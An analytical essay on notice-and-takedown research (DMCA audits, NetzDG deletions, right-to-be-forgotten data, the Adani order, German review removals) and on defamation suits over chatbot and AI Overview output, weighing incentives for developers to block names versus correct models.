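Supporters of copyright owners attacked the 2016 audit as soon as it appeared. Madigan and Hartline (2016), in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Notice and Takedown Debate*, called it "a policy piece masquerading as an independent study." They objected that nearly all the data concerned one search engine, Google. When Google delists a page, the page stays online, so the audit revealed little about sites such as YouTube and Facebook that host people's posts. They also thought the label "questionable" exaggerated the problem, because a remix isn't automatically fair use and Google evidently had no trouble finding the material if it complied with 97.5% of requests. Other critics pointed out that Google had helped pay for the research.

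Urban and her coauthors defended their standards for classifying notices in a 2017 reply. Keller and the law professor Annemarie Bridy also defended them in *Comments of Annemarie Bridy and Daphne Keller* (2017), a submission to the US Copyright Office. They explain that Facebook and YouTube didn't share their notices with Lumen. Even if they had, researchers couldn't have inspected the posts, because a post disappears when a host removes it, while a delisted page usually remains available. They consider it fair to count notices that fell short of the legal requirements, because Congress had specified what a valid notice must contain. They acknowledge that more varied funding would have been better, but note that the funders had no control over the work. They also disclose that Google had given money to Keller's center at Stanford and that one of them had worked at Google.

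The critics are right that the results should not be applied to all notices, as Urban and colleagues had themselves warned. The argument from Google's high compliance rate is less convincing, because a company might grant 97.5% of requests either because nearly all are clear or because it hardly checks them. The critics' best point is that a badly written notice often targets a real infringement. The 28.4% figure is therefore a poor measure of how much lawful speech was removed, though it is a reasonable measure of how careless the complaints were.

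Other researchers have found lower rates. *Facts and Where to Find Them* (Keller and Leerssen, 2020) cites an analysis by Daniel Seng that found substantive errors in 1.3% of notices and formal errors in 8.3%. Sharon Bar-Ziv and Niva Elkin-Koren studied complaints about Israeli websites and excluded a large group that had nothing to do with copyright. Of the rest, 5% concerned uses that were probably lawful, and at least 88% concerned clear infringements. *Empirical Approaches to Intermediary Liability* (Erickson and Kretschmer, 2019) reviewed 20 years of research on copyright takedowns and concluded that the potential for abuse is real but probably overstated.

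Companies also leave up material they should remove. In a survey of 219 people by the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, 62% said they had sent DMCA notices and received no response. The respondents weren't a random sample, and some of their notices may have been invalid. But Keller acknowledges that many studies of over-removal come from people who want to protect online speech. Keller also says better data from the other side would give a fuller picture.

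### What happens to the people who posted

A takedown can also discourage someone from posting other things. Penney, whose work on chilling effects emphasizes personal threats, tested this in a 2019 survey of 1,296 people. He asked them to imagine that they or a friend were notified that something they posted online had been removed after a copyright-style complaint. According to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 72% said they would be less likely to share things they had created, and 75% said they would be less likely to speak or write about certain topics. Only 34% said they would challenge a takedown they believed was mistaken, and women were noticeably less willing than men to do so.

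People's actual behavior seems to change much less. Researchers at the Citizens and Technology Lab and the Citizen Lab studied nearly 10,000 Twitter accounts that had been the subject of DMCA notices and found that they posted 3.2% fewer tweets afterwards. The researchers didn't analyze what the missing tweets would have been about. People may just have posted fewer pirated clips, as the law intends, but if a few stopped discussing a company that had threatened them, the loss could be serious even though the average drop was small. Still, 3.2% is far below the 75% of people who told Penney they would avoid certain topics, and I would put more weight on what people did than on what they imagined doing.

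The DMCA allows a user to send a counter-notice, a formal reply that can get the material restored, but hardly anyone does. Keller and Leerssen cite figures from the film industry's trade association showing that its members' reports of 25,235,151 web addresses drew eight counter-notices. Most of those addresses probably led to pirated films, whose uploaders had nothing to gain by identifying themselves. But many smaller companies told Urban's team that they had never received a counter-notice.

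People challenge removals more often when the process is easier. In a 2020 French government survey, 58% of people who had an upload blocked by a platform said they had challenged the most recent block, and 56% of those challenges succeeded. These were ordinary platform disputes, which are presumably less frightening than filing a counter-notice, a legal statement that may invite a lawsuit. The survey suggests that the tiny number of counter-notices is weak evidence that removals are correct.

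### Germany's law on illegal posts

Copyright is an unusual area of law, and most disputes over chatbots concern reputation instead. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 (NetzDG) is a closer comparison. It threatened large social networks with heavy fines if they systematically failed to remove certain illegal content, including insults and defamation. Critics predicted that the networks would delete anything that might be illegal.

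The networks' own reports don't show automatic compliance. Keller and Leerssen report that in the second half of 2018, YouTube received complaints about more than 250,000 items under the law and removed 54,644, about a fifth. It removed most of these for breaking its own Community Guidelines and consulted German law for only about 10,000 items. Legal pressure could still have contributed to the other removals, because a platform can avoid trouble with governments by writing rules stricter than the law. A moderator may then delete a lawful post under guidelines that exist partly because of the law, so the reason a company records for a removal is poor evidence of its cause.

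Deleting posts could also be legally risky. Techdirt's *German Court Tells Facebook It Can't Delete Comments* (2018) describes a Munich appeals court's ruling that Facebook violated a politician's freedom of expression by deleting her comment. She belonged to the nationalist AfD party. A developer whose chatbot refuses to answer a question has much less reason to worry about a ruling like this.

The largest study of deleted comments in Germany is *Preventing "Torrents of Hate" or Stifling Free Expression Online* (2024), by The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University. The study collected almost 1.3 million comments from 60 of the largest Facebook pages and YouTube channels in France, Germany and Sweden, and recorded which ones disappeared within two weeks in the summer of 2023. Legal experts then judged whether the deleted comments broke national law. The last column below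 uses the study's figures to estimate how many lawful comments disappeared per 1,000 posted, assuming the comments the experts judged were typical.

| Country and platform | Comments deleted | Lawful share of deletions | Lawful deletions per 1,000 comments |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Germany, Facebook | 0.58% | 99.7% | 6 |
| France, Facebook | 1.19% | 92.1% | 11 |
| Sweden, Facebook | 0.46% | 94.6% | 4 |
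| Germany, YouTube | 11.46% | 98.9% | 113 |
| France, YouTube | 7.23% | 87.5% | 63 |
| Sweden, YouTube | 4.07% | 94.6% | 39 |

The Future of Free Speech suggests that Germany's lawful shares could be very high because platforms deleted too much to avoid fines under NetzDG. The last column gives mixed support for this. On YouTube, lawful comments disappeared most often in Germany, but on Facebook they disappeared about twice as often in France as in Germany, although NetzDG applied to both platforms. An earlier study of five Danish Facebook pages found that only 1.1% of deleted comments were illegal, so the lawful share was almost as high as in Germany, even though Denmark was not subject to NetzDG.

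A more basic problem is that the researchers couldn't tell whether the platform, the owner of the page or the commenter had deleted a comment. A newspaper may delete spam and insults because they annoy its readers, and people delete their own comments out of embarrassment. These count as deletions of lawful speech, though they can happen without a takedown law. Since few comments are illegal, ordinary tidying up will remove mostly lawful ones. The lawful share of deleted comments also depends on how much speech a country prohibits. France, which had the lowest shares, has special offenses for defaming the president, members of parliament and other officials.

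To isolate NetzDG's effect, researchers would need to know who deleted each comment and compare deletions before and after the law with those in a similar country without such a law. *Enforcement Through the Network*, a law journal comment, also questions whether NetzDG alone caused any chilling effect. It describes the law as part of about a decade of growing tension between European lawmakers and social media companies.

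The same debate now concerns the European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and fully since February 2024. In *Moderating Hate or Moderating Rights*, Alkiviadou (2025) argues that tight deadlines, unclear law and reliance on AI lead platforms to remove too much. She works for the think tank that ran the comment study, and her paper critiques the laws without providing a new count of deletions. The 2023 comments can't show the Act's effect because the researchers collected them just before it applied, but they could serve as a baseline for a repeat study. The Act also gives users more procedural rights, so it might discourage some wrongful removals while encouraging others.

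### Making wrongful removal cost something

Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec ran an experiment to test a system that makes platforms pay for wrongful removals. A person whose content was removed can pay a deposit to challenge the decision before an independent body. If the challenge succeeds, the person gets the deposit back and the platform pays.

According to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, the system discouraged platforms from removing everything that drew a complaint, and more creators took part in the process. The number of correctly decided cases rose significantly. An experiment can't reproduce the pressures on a real company with millions of complaints, and a deposit may put off people with little money. But the experiment and the American provider's request for a sworn statement in the Oxford test together suggest that over-removal depends on what the law asks of the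 complainant and what a company loses by being wrong, and that liability doesn't make it inevitable.

### From deleted posts to refused answers

The takedown studies make it plausible that a chatbot developer would give in to weak complaints, because one answer about a mayor is worth as little to the developer as one reader's comment is to a news site. Dara's results also suggest that the response may be much broader than the complaint. The site that deleted 15 comments to deal with one acted roughly like a developer that blocks a name to stop one false allegation. A name block goes further because it also stops answers to future questions.

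The rates in these studies can't be used as estimates of over-refusal. Most of the research concerns copyright, where removing a copy gives the company a legal defense. A developer that blocks a name may prevent the next false statement, but it gets no comparable defense for the previous ones, which makes blocking less attractive than a takedown. However, the developer may also be liable for its own output in a way that a web host isn't for a user's post, which makes blocking more attractive.

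Refusals are also harder to challenge. The author of a deleted post knows what it said, often has a copy, and can publish it elsewhere or demand its return. When a chatbot refuses to discuss the mayor, there is no author to object, and the user can't tell whether the missing answer would have been true, false or useless. She may find the same facts in a newspaper, much as a page that Google delists remains online, but only if she knows there is something worth looking for. Only 34% of Penney's respondents would contest the removal of their own work, and probably far fewer people would contest the absence of an answer they have never seen.

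A takedown can also leave a public record. Urban and colleagues could compare a complaint with the page it targeted because Google had sent the complaint to Lumen and the page was often still online. A chatbot's refusal happens in a private conversation, and outsiders can't compare it with any complaint that led to it unless the developer publishes that complaint. Chatbots are easier to study in one way, because researchers can ask the same question about many different people and see who gets an answer.

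A penalty like the one Fiala and Husovec tested could in principle work for chatbots. In the earlier example, blocking the mayor's name cost the developer $700 a year, while correcting the model cost $24,000, including the remaining legal risk. If one in 20 of the 20,000 queries about the mayor led to a successful challenge and the developer owed $25 each time, blocking would cost $25,700, more than correcting the model. But 1,000 people would have to realize they had been blocked and care enough to complain. Someone would then have to decide, without a deleted post to review, whether the chatbot could have answered them accurately.

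## Who used takedown systems and whom they protected

The studies of over-removal mostly asked whether complaints were valid, and paid less attention to who sent them. The records offer mixed evidence that takedown systems favor people who can threaten a lawsuit. If they do, famous and wealthy complainants should win removals more often than others. Fame helped less than one might expect, and in Europe it made removal less likely. Persistence and professional help seem to have mattered more.

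### Complainants who borrowed copyright law

The Stanford Center for Internet and Society reports that 55% of the copyright takedown notices in Urban and Quilter's 2006 audit involved disputes between competitors. Smaller web companies later told Urban's team that some people deliberately misused notices to harass competitors, settle personal disputes or silence critics. According to *Facts and Where to Find Them*, some platforms automatically accepted requests from senders they trusted, or let those senders remove material directly. This gave large copyright owners an advantage, since a photographer who complains once a year probably can't earn the trust that a film studio can by sending notices every day.

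*Behind the Scenes of Online Copyright Enforcement* (Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren, 2018) examined 9,890 requests from May to October 2013 for Google to remove search results from Israeli websites. The senders all used Google's copyright procedure, but 66% of the requests, or about 6,500, had nothing to do with copyright. Most of these were complaints about material that the sender considered inaccurate, defamatory or misleading.

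Most of these requests came from a single abusive requester, according to the Stanford center, so they don't show that many people in the country were using copyright law to clean up their reputations. The 66% is good evidence that a determined person can flood a takedown system, but poor evidence of how often people in general misuse one. It also can't show whether prominent people benefit, because a persistent person who wasn't prominent could have sent the same requests.

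Big companies dominated the genuine copyright complaints. Software accounted for 87% of them, and Microsoft sent more than anyone else. Nobody filed a counter-notice during the six months.

### The right to be forgotten

The best evidence that takedown systems don't favor the powerful comes from Europe. In May 2014 the European Union's highest court ruled that people can ask a search engine to delist pages, or drop them from the results for their name, if the information is inaccurate, inadequate, irrelevant or excessive. The search engine has to weigh the person's privacy against the public's interest in finding the information. The page can still appear in searches that don't include the name.

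Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues (2019), in *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten*, analyzed the requests that Google handled in the first five years. About 503,000 requesters asked it to delist 3.2 million web addresses, and Google refused 55.5% of them. From January 2016 its reviewers also recorded what kind of requester was asking:

| Requester | Share of addresses requested | Share that Google delisted |
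|---|---:|---:|
| Private individual | 84.3% | 46.5% |
| Minor | 5.6% | 77.2% |
| Public figure outside government | 4.0% | 37.7% |
| Politician or government official | 3.5% | 13.2% |
| Company | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| On behalf of a dead person | 0.4% | 24.3% |

Private individuals made most of the requests to Google and succeeded about three and a half times as often as politicians. Politicians and companies had the lowest success rates, but they should have had the highest if Google had been giving in to whoever could cause it the most trouble.

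Other figures also show that most requests come from private individuals. Fortune (2015) reported that the Guardian had found data on more than 220,000 early requests in the source code of Google's website, and that over 95% came from ordinary people. Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law* reports that private individuals made 90.7% of requests from 2016 to February 2025. That is higher than the 84.3% in the table partly because it counts requests, and one request can list many addresses. Google had refused to delist 48.7% of the addresses it had decided on.

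The law explains much of this pattern. It requires Google to count a requester's public role as a reason to keep a page, and it gives companies no right to delisting. Google also assigned every request to a human reviewer, and it ran little risk by refusing. The Stanford center notes that few people took a refusal to a regulator, and that regulators often agreed with Google when they did. A defamation threat against a chatbot developer has almost none of these features, and no rule requires the developer to be stricter with public figures than with private individuals.

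The findings warrant caution because Google employees wrote the study, using labels that Google's reviewers had assigned. They withheld the addresses to protect the requesters' privacy, so outsiders can't check the decisions. "Private individual" was also the default label for anyone who didn't fit another category, so it presumably included rich people who weren't well known, such as a landlord unknown outside his town. The table is therefore decent evidence of whether fame helped but weak evidence of whether wealth did.

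The data on frequent requesters come closer to testing the effect of money. The 1,000 busiest requesters, 0.2% of the total, were mostly law firms and reputation management companies, which clients pay to improve what people find about them online. They submitted 16.3% of the addresses but obtained 23.4% of the delistings. Given the overall success rate of 44.5%, this means Google delisted about 64% of the addresses they submitted and about 41% of everyone else's.

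That gap could have arisen even if Google wasn't afraid of law firms, because professionals can turn down hopeless clients and know how to fill in the form. Among requests filed after reviewers began keeping detailed records in 2016, 25.8% failed because of the requester's own errors, such as giving an incomplete address. Someone who hires a professional avoids those errors, so money can help even if the reviewers are fair.

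It can also help a client hide a lot of material at once. Three quarters of requesters listed five web addresses or fewer, while the 1,000 most active averaged more than 500 each, and one listed 8,222. Bertram and colleagues acknowledge that some firms use the system to change what searchers can learn about their clients.

Careful review doesn't catch everything, either. A businessman convicted of benefit fraud sent Google documents that appeared to show his acquittal, and reviewers delisted 150 web addresses. He later asked Google to delist pages about another conviction, for forging court documents about his acquittal. The reviewers then realized his original evidence was fake and restored all 150.

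Powerful requesters may be making more use of takedown systems. Polskie Radio's *Surge in Polish requests to remove search results* (2026) reports that requests from Poland rose from about 13,800 in 2024 to nearly 24,200 in 2025. Private individuals still sent over 90% of them, but companies, public institutions and politicians were using the system more. If Google still treats these groups as it did before 2019, it will refuse most of their requests.

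### The Adani order in India

A company that can afford a lawsuit may be able to get a court order first and then take it to the platforms. Adani Enterprises, part of the Indian conglomerate led by the billionaire Gautam Adani, did this in Delhi in September 2025. It sued several journalists and websites, and two days later, on September 6, a judge ordered them to take down allegedly defamatory articles and posts without having heard their side.

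The Wire reports that the judge restrained only reports that were unverified, unsubstantiated and defamatory on their face, and refused to prohibit "fair, verified and substantiated reporting". But the company had considerable influence over which reports were treated as defamatory. According to Reporters Without Borders' *Court allows Adani subsidiary to demand removal of content it deems defamatory*, the order extended to "similar" content from people whom the lawsuit didn't name. Adani could pass on links to such content, and platforms such as Google and Meta then had 36 hours to delete it.

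On September 16 the Indian government's information ministry, acting on a note from the company, demanded the removal of 138 YouTube videos and 83 Instagram posts. They included satire and interviews that mentioned Adani only in passing, according to The News Minute's *‘Journos should have been heard’*. Reporters Without Borders says the ministry called itself a mere "post office" and did not check whether the material met the judge's conditions.

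Four of the journalists appealed, and on September 18 another judge set the order aside for them because the first judge should have heard them before ordering removals. He added that it would not be feasible to restore the articles if they were later found not to be defamatory. His ruling left in place the part of the order about unnamed people. A week later a different judge released a fifth journalist, Paranjoy Guha Thakurta, from the order until a new hearing, as Bar & Bench's *Delhi court lifts gag order against Paranjoy Guha Thakurta* (2025) reports.

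The news site Newslaundry and the journalist Ravish Kumar challenged the ministry's notices separately. Within three weeks, they had won most of what they asked for, and Adani agreed not to seek the removal of any more of their existing material. But Rediff's *Won't ask Ravish, Newslaundry to remove content, Adani tells HC* (2025) reports that the work they had already taken down would stay offline while the lawsuit continued.

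A lawyer for Adani, quoted in Nieman Reports' *India’s Powerful Turn to Lawfare to Stifle the Press*, defended the suit as a response to an unjust campaign against the group. The appeal rulings were about procedure and did not decide whether the reporting was true, so some of the articles may have been defamatory.

Winning an appeal over a takedown also doesn't end a journalist's legal risk. Ravi Nair, one of the four, lost a separate criminal defamation case brought by the Adani Group. Bar & Bench's *Gujarat High Court rejects journalist Ravi Nair's plea for interim release* (2026) reports that he was on bail during his appeal, but went back into custody in September 2026 because a court said he had missed hearings. His lawyer disputed the court's account of his absences. In November the High Court rejected his attempt to add evidence, according to LiveLaw's *Adani Defamation Case* (2026).

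The Delhi order is a clear example of a takedown system serving a powerful litigant. But it is a poor guide to how platforms respond to an ordinary lawyer's letter, because Google and Meta faced a court order and a government ministry, which are much harder to ignore than a letter.

### Restaurant reviews in Germany

German businesses can get criticism removed without a large legal budget. German courts allow a business to challenge an online review by saying that it has no record of the reviewer as a customer, and they generally order the platform to remove the review unless there is evidence to the contrary. Google's *Appealing a removed review in Germany* says that most of the defamation requests it gets in Germany rely on this argument, and that a removal doesn't necessarily mean the business proved anything.

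The reviewer can keep the review online by supplying evidence such as a receipt or a photo, but somebody who paid cash for lunch six months ago may have neither. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, reports that if the reviewer doesn't reply in time, the review disappears whether or not it was accurate.

The same article cites Fast Company's finding that Germany accounts for 99.97% of Google Maps reviews removed for defamation in the European Union. This is some of the best available evidence that law changes what a platform shows. Google runs the same product in France and Germany, so its general caution can't explain a difference this large. German businesses may also be unusually quick to complain, but the low legal threshold gives them a good reason to complain.

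In 2026 Google began showing on German business pages how many reviews it had removed after defamation complaints in the past year. Google's *Defamation Removal Notices in Germany* lists the ranges that users may see, up to "over 250". PPC Land describes a screenshot, shared on LinkedIn by the technology executive Steven Renwick, of this top label on the page of a fried chicken restaurant with 4.7 stars from 3,270 reviews.

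If the restaurant had removed exactly 250 reviews, all of them one-star, restoring them would lower its rating to about 4.4. It could then lose a lot of customers, because many people may consider only restaurants with at least 4.5 stars, according to The Local (2026). The real effect could be smaller, since some of the removed reviews may have given two or three stars.

Some of them may also have been fake. A restaurant can't easily prove that a stranger never ate there, and a competitor can seriously damage its rating by getting enough friends to post bad reviews. Google says it blocked or removed more than 292 million rule-breaking reviews worldwide in 2025. The German rule therefore addresses a real harm, but it does so by making honest customers prove they were customers.

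A fried chicken restaurant isn't as prominent as a senator, but it has an advantage over its critics because it has much more at stake. The owner may gain thousands of euros from a better rating and can complain about every bad review, while each reviewer has only one review and gains nothing by defending it. Future customers would benefit from the removed warnings, but they don't know which ones were removed.

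These removals can also affect chatbots. PPC Land reports that Google's business pages supply data to its Gemini models. Gemini could therefore recommend a restaurant partly because Google had removed its worst reviews after defamation complaints, even if nobody had threatened Google over Gemini's answers.

### Special treatment without a legal threat

Prominent people can also get better treatment without complaining. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Facebook had a program called cross-check for politicians, celebrities and other high-profile users. Facebook could immediately delete an ordinary user's post if it appeared to break the rules, but a similar post by someone in the program often stayed up until employees had reviewed it again. Some users in the program were exempt from certain penalties. The program covered at least 5.8 million accounts in 2020.

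People could get this treatment without sending a lawyer's letter, because Facebook mainly wanted to avoid the embarrassment of wrongly deleting a famous person's post. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, concluded in December 2022 that the program seemed designed more to satisfy business concerns than to advance the human rights commitments Meta had cited.

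A second review before removing a post is sensible when a mistake would affect millions of readers, or when a journalist posts violent footage to document a war. But the delay can hurt people with less power. In a 2019 case described by the Journal, a famous footballer posted nude photos of a woman, and Facebook left them up for more than a day.

Cross-check is only loosely comparable to chatbots because it protected what prominent people said, whereas takedown systems protect people from what others say about them. Still, it shows that companies have reasons other than lawsuits to treat famous people carefully. Dara's experiment in India also suggests this, since companies spent their legal effort on content they considered important.

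If a chatbot is more careful about senators than about plumbers, its developer may be afraid of being sued or of bad publicity, or may have tested the model mainly on famous names. Fear of being sued is a more convincing explanation if the chatbot's behavior changes soon after a complaint, or if two equally famous people get different treatment after only one of them complains.

### People who never complained

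Because takedown records begin with a complaint, they leave out everyone who suffered the same harm but didn't file one. Including those people could reverse the conclusion that the right-to-be-forgotten data seems to support.

Suppose 100,000 private people and 100 public figures each have one harmful page in their search results. If 1% of the private people and half of the public figures complain, Google receives 1,000 requests from private people, 95% of the total, and 50 from public figures. At the success rates in the table above, about 465 private people and 19 public figures get the page delisted.

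In this example, 19% of the harmed public figures got help, compared with less than 0.5% of the harmed private people, so the public figures were about 40 times as likely to be protected. This gap isn't visible in the requests alone, because most came from private people, whose requests were also granted more often. The numbers of people harmed and the complaint rates are invented, and the real gap could be much smaller, but Google's data can't rule out a gap of this size because they don't include harmed people who never filed a request.

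Complaint rates appear to vary for reasons other than harm. Bertram and colleagues found that requests ranged from 3 to 20 web addresses per 1,000 internet users across the countries they studied, even though people in all of them could use the same procedure. Some of that variation reflects differences in exposure. British and Italian newspapers, for example, are more likely than German and French ones to name people in crime stories. But some people probably don't know they can complain, and others may worry that a complaint will draw attention to the page.

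Keller has called for better data from defamation plaintiffs, which would help show how often companies wrongly reject valid complaints. But this data would leave out people who were harmed and never complained. To find them, researchers would have to take a random sample of the population, search for each person's name, and ask those with harmful results whether they had ever tried to get the results removed.

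## Defamation suits over AI output and what courts have decided

A defamation suit leaves a fuller record than a takedown request because the plaintiff has to describe the false statement and the harm, and the developer has to argue in public that it shouldn't pay. But few people have sued. *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, counts nine defamation claims over AI output in US courts by June 2026. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* counted at least six in November 2025. The notable US rulings since June came in older suits against Google.

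### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT answered that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from the foundation as its chief financial officer. Walters had never held that job, and the lawsuit contained no such accusation.

Riehl had good reasons to doubt the answer. He sat on the foundation's board, he had seen ChatGPT invent things before, and its training data ended before the lawsuit began. Goldman writes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Riehl knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

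Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia anyway. Lambert reports that the court refused to dismiss the case at the outset and gave no explanation. After both sides had gathered evidence, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. She gave three reasons, each of which would have been enough:

- Meaning: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact.
- Fault: Walters had not shown negligence, and the evidence ruled out actual malice.
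- Damages: Walters admitted under questioning that he had lost nothing.

The first reason is narrow. Loeb & Loeb's case note *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) attributes the result both to OpenAI's warnings and to Riehl's admission that he hadn't believed the output. An employer who asks a chatbot about a job applicant may see the same warnings but have no inside knowledge that would make her doubt the answer. Goldman points out that if the warnings were enough on their own, such suits would be pointless.

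A commentary from the think tank AEI welcomes the ruling because it encourages developers to be open about their products' errors. That openness is a benefit, but a warning takes a developer almost no effort and leaves the false statement in place. The second reason gives developers a better incentive. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had gone to great lengths to reduce hallucinations, and Walters offered no expert to rebut this. Walters argued that it was negligent to release a model known to make things up. Cason replied that under such a rule, a developer would be liable for every error "no matter the care it took".

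Her ruling therefore rewards general work on accuracy, even if nobody at the company checked what the model produced about Walters. Goldman worries that courts will measure the largest developer against an industry standard that it effectively sets, while smaller companies struggle to meet it.

OpenAI also had a reason to emphasize Walters's fame, since a public figure must prove actual malice. Its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) begins its account of the facts by arguing that Walters is a nationally known public figure. Cason agreed, partly because Walters put his audience at 1.2 million for each 15-minute segment of his show. But Walters hadn't even proved negligence, so a private person with the same evidence would have lost too.

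報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese survey of foreign disputes, found no report of an appeal by mid-November 2026. Tedone (2026), in *AI one year on*, notes that the decision rests on Georgia's defamation law and American free speech principles, so it carries less weight in other countries. The case is also a poor test of how a stronger plaintiff would do. Still, OpenAI needed at least six lawyers from three firms to defeat a man who admitted he had lost nothing. This supports the earlier point that defending even a weak claim can cost a developer far more than blocking a name.

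### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, who had already settled a similar suit against Meta, spent much longer complaining before he sued Google. His account, which Adams had to accept as true for her ruling, begins in December 2023, when he learned that Google's Bard chatbot was linking him to a white supremacist and would argue for his execution if asked. He posted about it on X and tagged Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A Google employee contacted him the same day. Two months later she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned.

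Google's legal department received letters from Robby Starbuck dated July 31 and August 12, 2025. The first of the 22 statements in his suit appeared two days after the second letter. When he sued for $15 million that October, a Google spokesperson said the claims mostly concerned Bard hallucinations "that we addressed in 2023", according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. But all 22 statements date from 2025, and Adams treated the Bard answers only as possible evidence of Google's state of mind.

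Google relied heavily on the Walters decision when it asked Adams to dismiss the suit. She refused because Cason had ruled on evidence about what Riehl knew and which warnings he saw, while she had only Starbuck's complaint, which didn't mention warnings. Delaware law also doesn't require the recipient to have believed the statement. The warnings may still help Google later, but Google will first have to show what they said and who saw them.

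Some of Starbuck's allegations rest on the chatbot's own statements. He says it told him that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users, and that Google had deliberately biased it against people whose politics its executives disliked. Google objected that he was asking the court to trust a chatbot he accuses of constantly making things up. Adams allowed both allegations because, without evidence, she couldn't rule out that the software tracks its users and understands its own design. She called this theory "sensational", and *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) focuses on it.

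The argument based on the chatbot's confession will probably do badly once engineers testify. A language model doesn't normally have access to other people's conversations or to its developers' motives, and a user who asks it to confess may get a confession that is merely plausible. Starbuck's argument about invented sources has a similar weakness. A reporter who invents a source almost certainly knows that the story is unreliable, but a language model can invent one without any employee knowing.

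The letters are much better evidence. Adams noted that courts have allowed an inference of actual malice when a publisher knows or suspects an error but refuses to acknowledge or retract it. Starbuck can now seek Google's internal records of what its staff did after the letters arrived. Google will have a good defense if the records show that staff quickly corrected the statements he had identified, but its general warnings may not count for much if nobody did anything.

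The ruling is a modest victory, however, because Delaware requires little of a complaint, as Volokh discusses in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026). Starbuck's evidence of harm is also thin. He alleges that two people asked him about false claims or repeated them to him, and that he fears an attack on his family. Adams accepted the fear as a form of emotional distress, but Starbuck still has to prove that the falsehoods caused it.

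### Keene v. Google

James Keene's suit has some of the same strengths and doesn't depend on chatbot output that reads like a confession. Keene is an author whose undercover work for the FBI became the television series *Black Bird*. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that Google's AI Overviews stated in May 2025 that he was serving a life sentence, and later stated that the sentence was for murdering three women. The system probably confused him with the prisoner the FBI had sent him to befriend.

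Keene says he complained twice that month and again after June 27, and that Google privately apologized for an "unknown error". In September 2026, Thomas Durkin, a federal judge in Illinois, let part of the case proceed. He treated Keene as a limited public figure, meaning a public figure only on certain subjects, so Keene must prove actual malice.

In a brief filed that January, Google had argued that the attached disclaimers would keep ordinary users from believing that AI Overviews convey facts, Mealey's *Google* (2026) reports. Durkin found that the parties disagreed about whether a disclaimer had appeared. Even if one had, the argument is awkward for Google, which puts these answers at the top of its search results to inform people.

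Keene filed a new version of his complaint in October that includes statements from 2026. He alleges that in June an AI Overview again said he was serving a life sentence, this time in Butner, North Carolina. The statements he quotes from September are closer to the truth. One called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin", and another said he was sentenced to ten years in 1996 for a conspiracy involving marijuana and weapons. He denies that he was a kingpin or had anything to do with guns. He demands at least $2.5 million on the complaint's first page and what looks like $250 million further on.

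The alleged apology could hurt Google because it suggests that somebody there read the complaint and agreed that the answer was wrong. But if courts gave the apology too much weight, companies might stop admitting mistakes. It would be better to concentrate on what Google did afterwards, because the law should encourage companies to apologize and then fix the answer.

### Wolf River, Battle and Grybniak

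Wolf River Electric, which was little known outside Minnesota, seems to have the strongest US case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) explains that the company appears not to be a public figure and seems to have evidence of real losses. It can therefore win by proving negligence, at least for losses it can document.

Wolf River's sales staff noticed canceled contracts in late 2024, and former customers said they had read on Google about a lawsuit by the state attorney general. One customer canceled a $150,000 contract in March 2025 even though the company's chief executive had explained that the lawsuit didn't exist. TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims* reports that a newspaper article cited by the AI Overview mentioned Wolf River, but not as a defendant.

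Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. These figures may be hard to prove. The company would have to lose about 165 contracts of $150,000 each to lose $24.7 million in sales, and more to lose that much in profit. But even a few documented cancellations would put it in a much better position than Walters.

No court has yet decided whether Google was negligent. Google tried to move the case to federal court, which large companies often prefer, but a federal judge sent it back in January 2026 because Google had missed a 30-day deadline. The deadline ran from Wolf River's letter claiming $24.7 million, which showed that the case was large enough for federal court. 報新聞 found no ruling on the substance by mid-November, 20 months after the suit began, by which time a smaller company might have run out of money.

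Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft, alleging that Bing had confused him with a convicted man of a similar name. In 2024 a federal court sent his claim to arbitration. Arbitration is usually confidential, so there may never be a public ruling, and outsiders may not learn whether he won or whether Microsoft changed its product.

The eighth and ninth claims on Volokh's list raise a different problem because much of the damaging information is true. The US Securities and Exchange Commission accused the entrepreneur Sergii Grybniak of fraud in a sale of crypto tokens that raised about $600,000. A court found that he had sold the tokens without registering them but left the fraud allegations for trial. He then settled without admitting anything and agreed to a $100,000 penalty.

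Grybniak sued Google and X because their AI systems stated that a federal court had found him responsible for deception or fraud. Volokh thinks one answer accurately attributed the fraud accusation to the SEC but appears to be wrong about the court. Grybniak says both companies' systems kept producing such statements after he reported the error.

Newspapers often face claims like this, and American law forgives small inaccuracies when the gist is true. It is debatable whether the difference between an accusation and a finding of fraud is small. An investor considering Grybniak's next project would want to know about both the SEC's accusation and the penalty. If a developer responded by blocking his name, the investor would lose that information along with the error. A narrower filter would have to distinguish what the SEC alleged from what the court decided, which is the distinction the AI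 systems allegedly got wrong.

### Courts in Germany and elsewhere

German plaintiffs have done better so far. The plaintiffs in the Munich case were the publisher Verlagshaus24 and its subsidiary GeraMond, according to *Google found responsible for AI generated search results*. A university commentary describes both as medium-sized (UTS, 2026). In January 2026, a search for the parent company's name together with the German word for a fraud scheme produced an AI Overview that accused the company of disreputable practices, including trapping customers in subscriptions and billing them after phone calls that never took place. The system had confused the publishers with other companies suspected of fraud.

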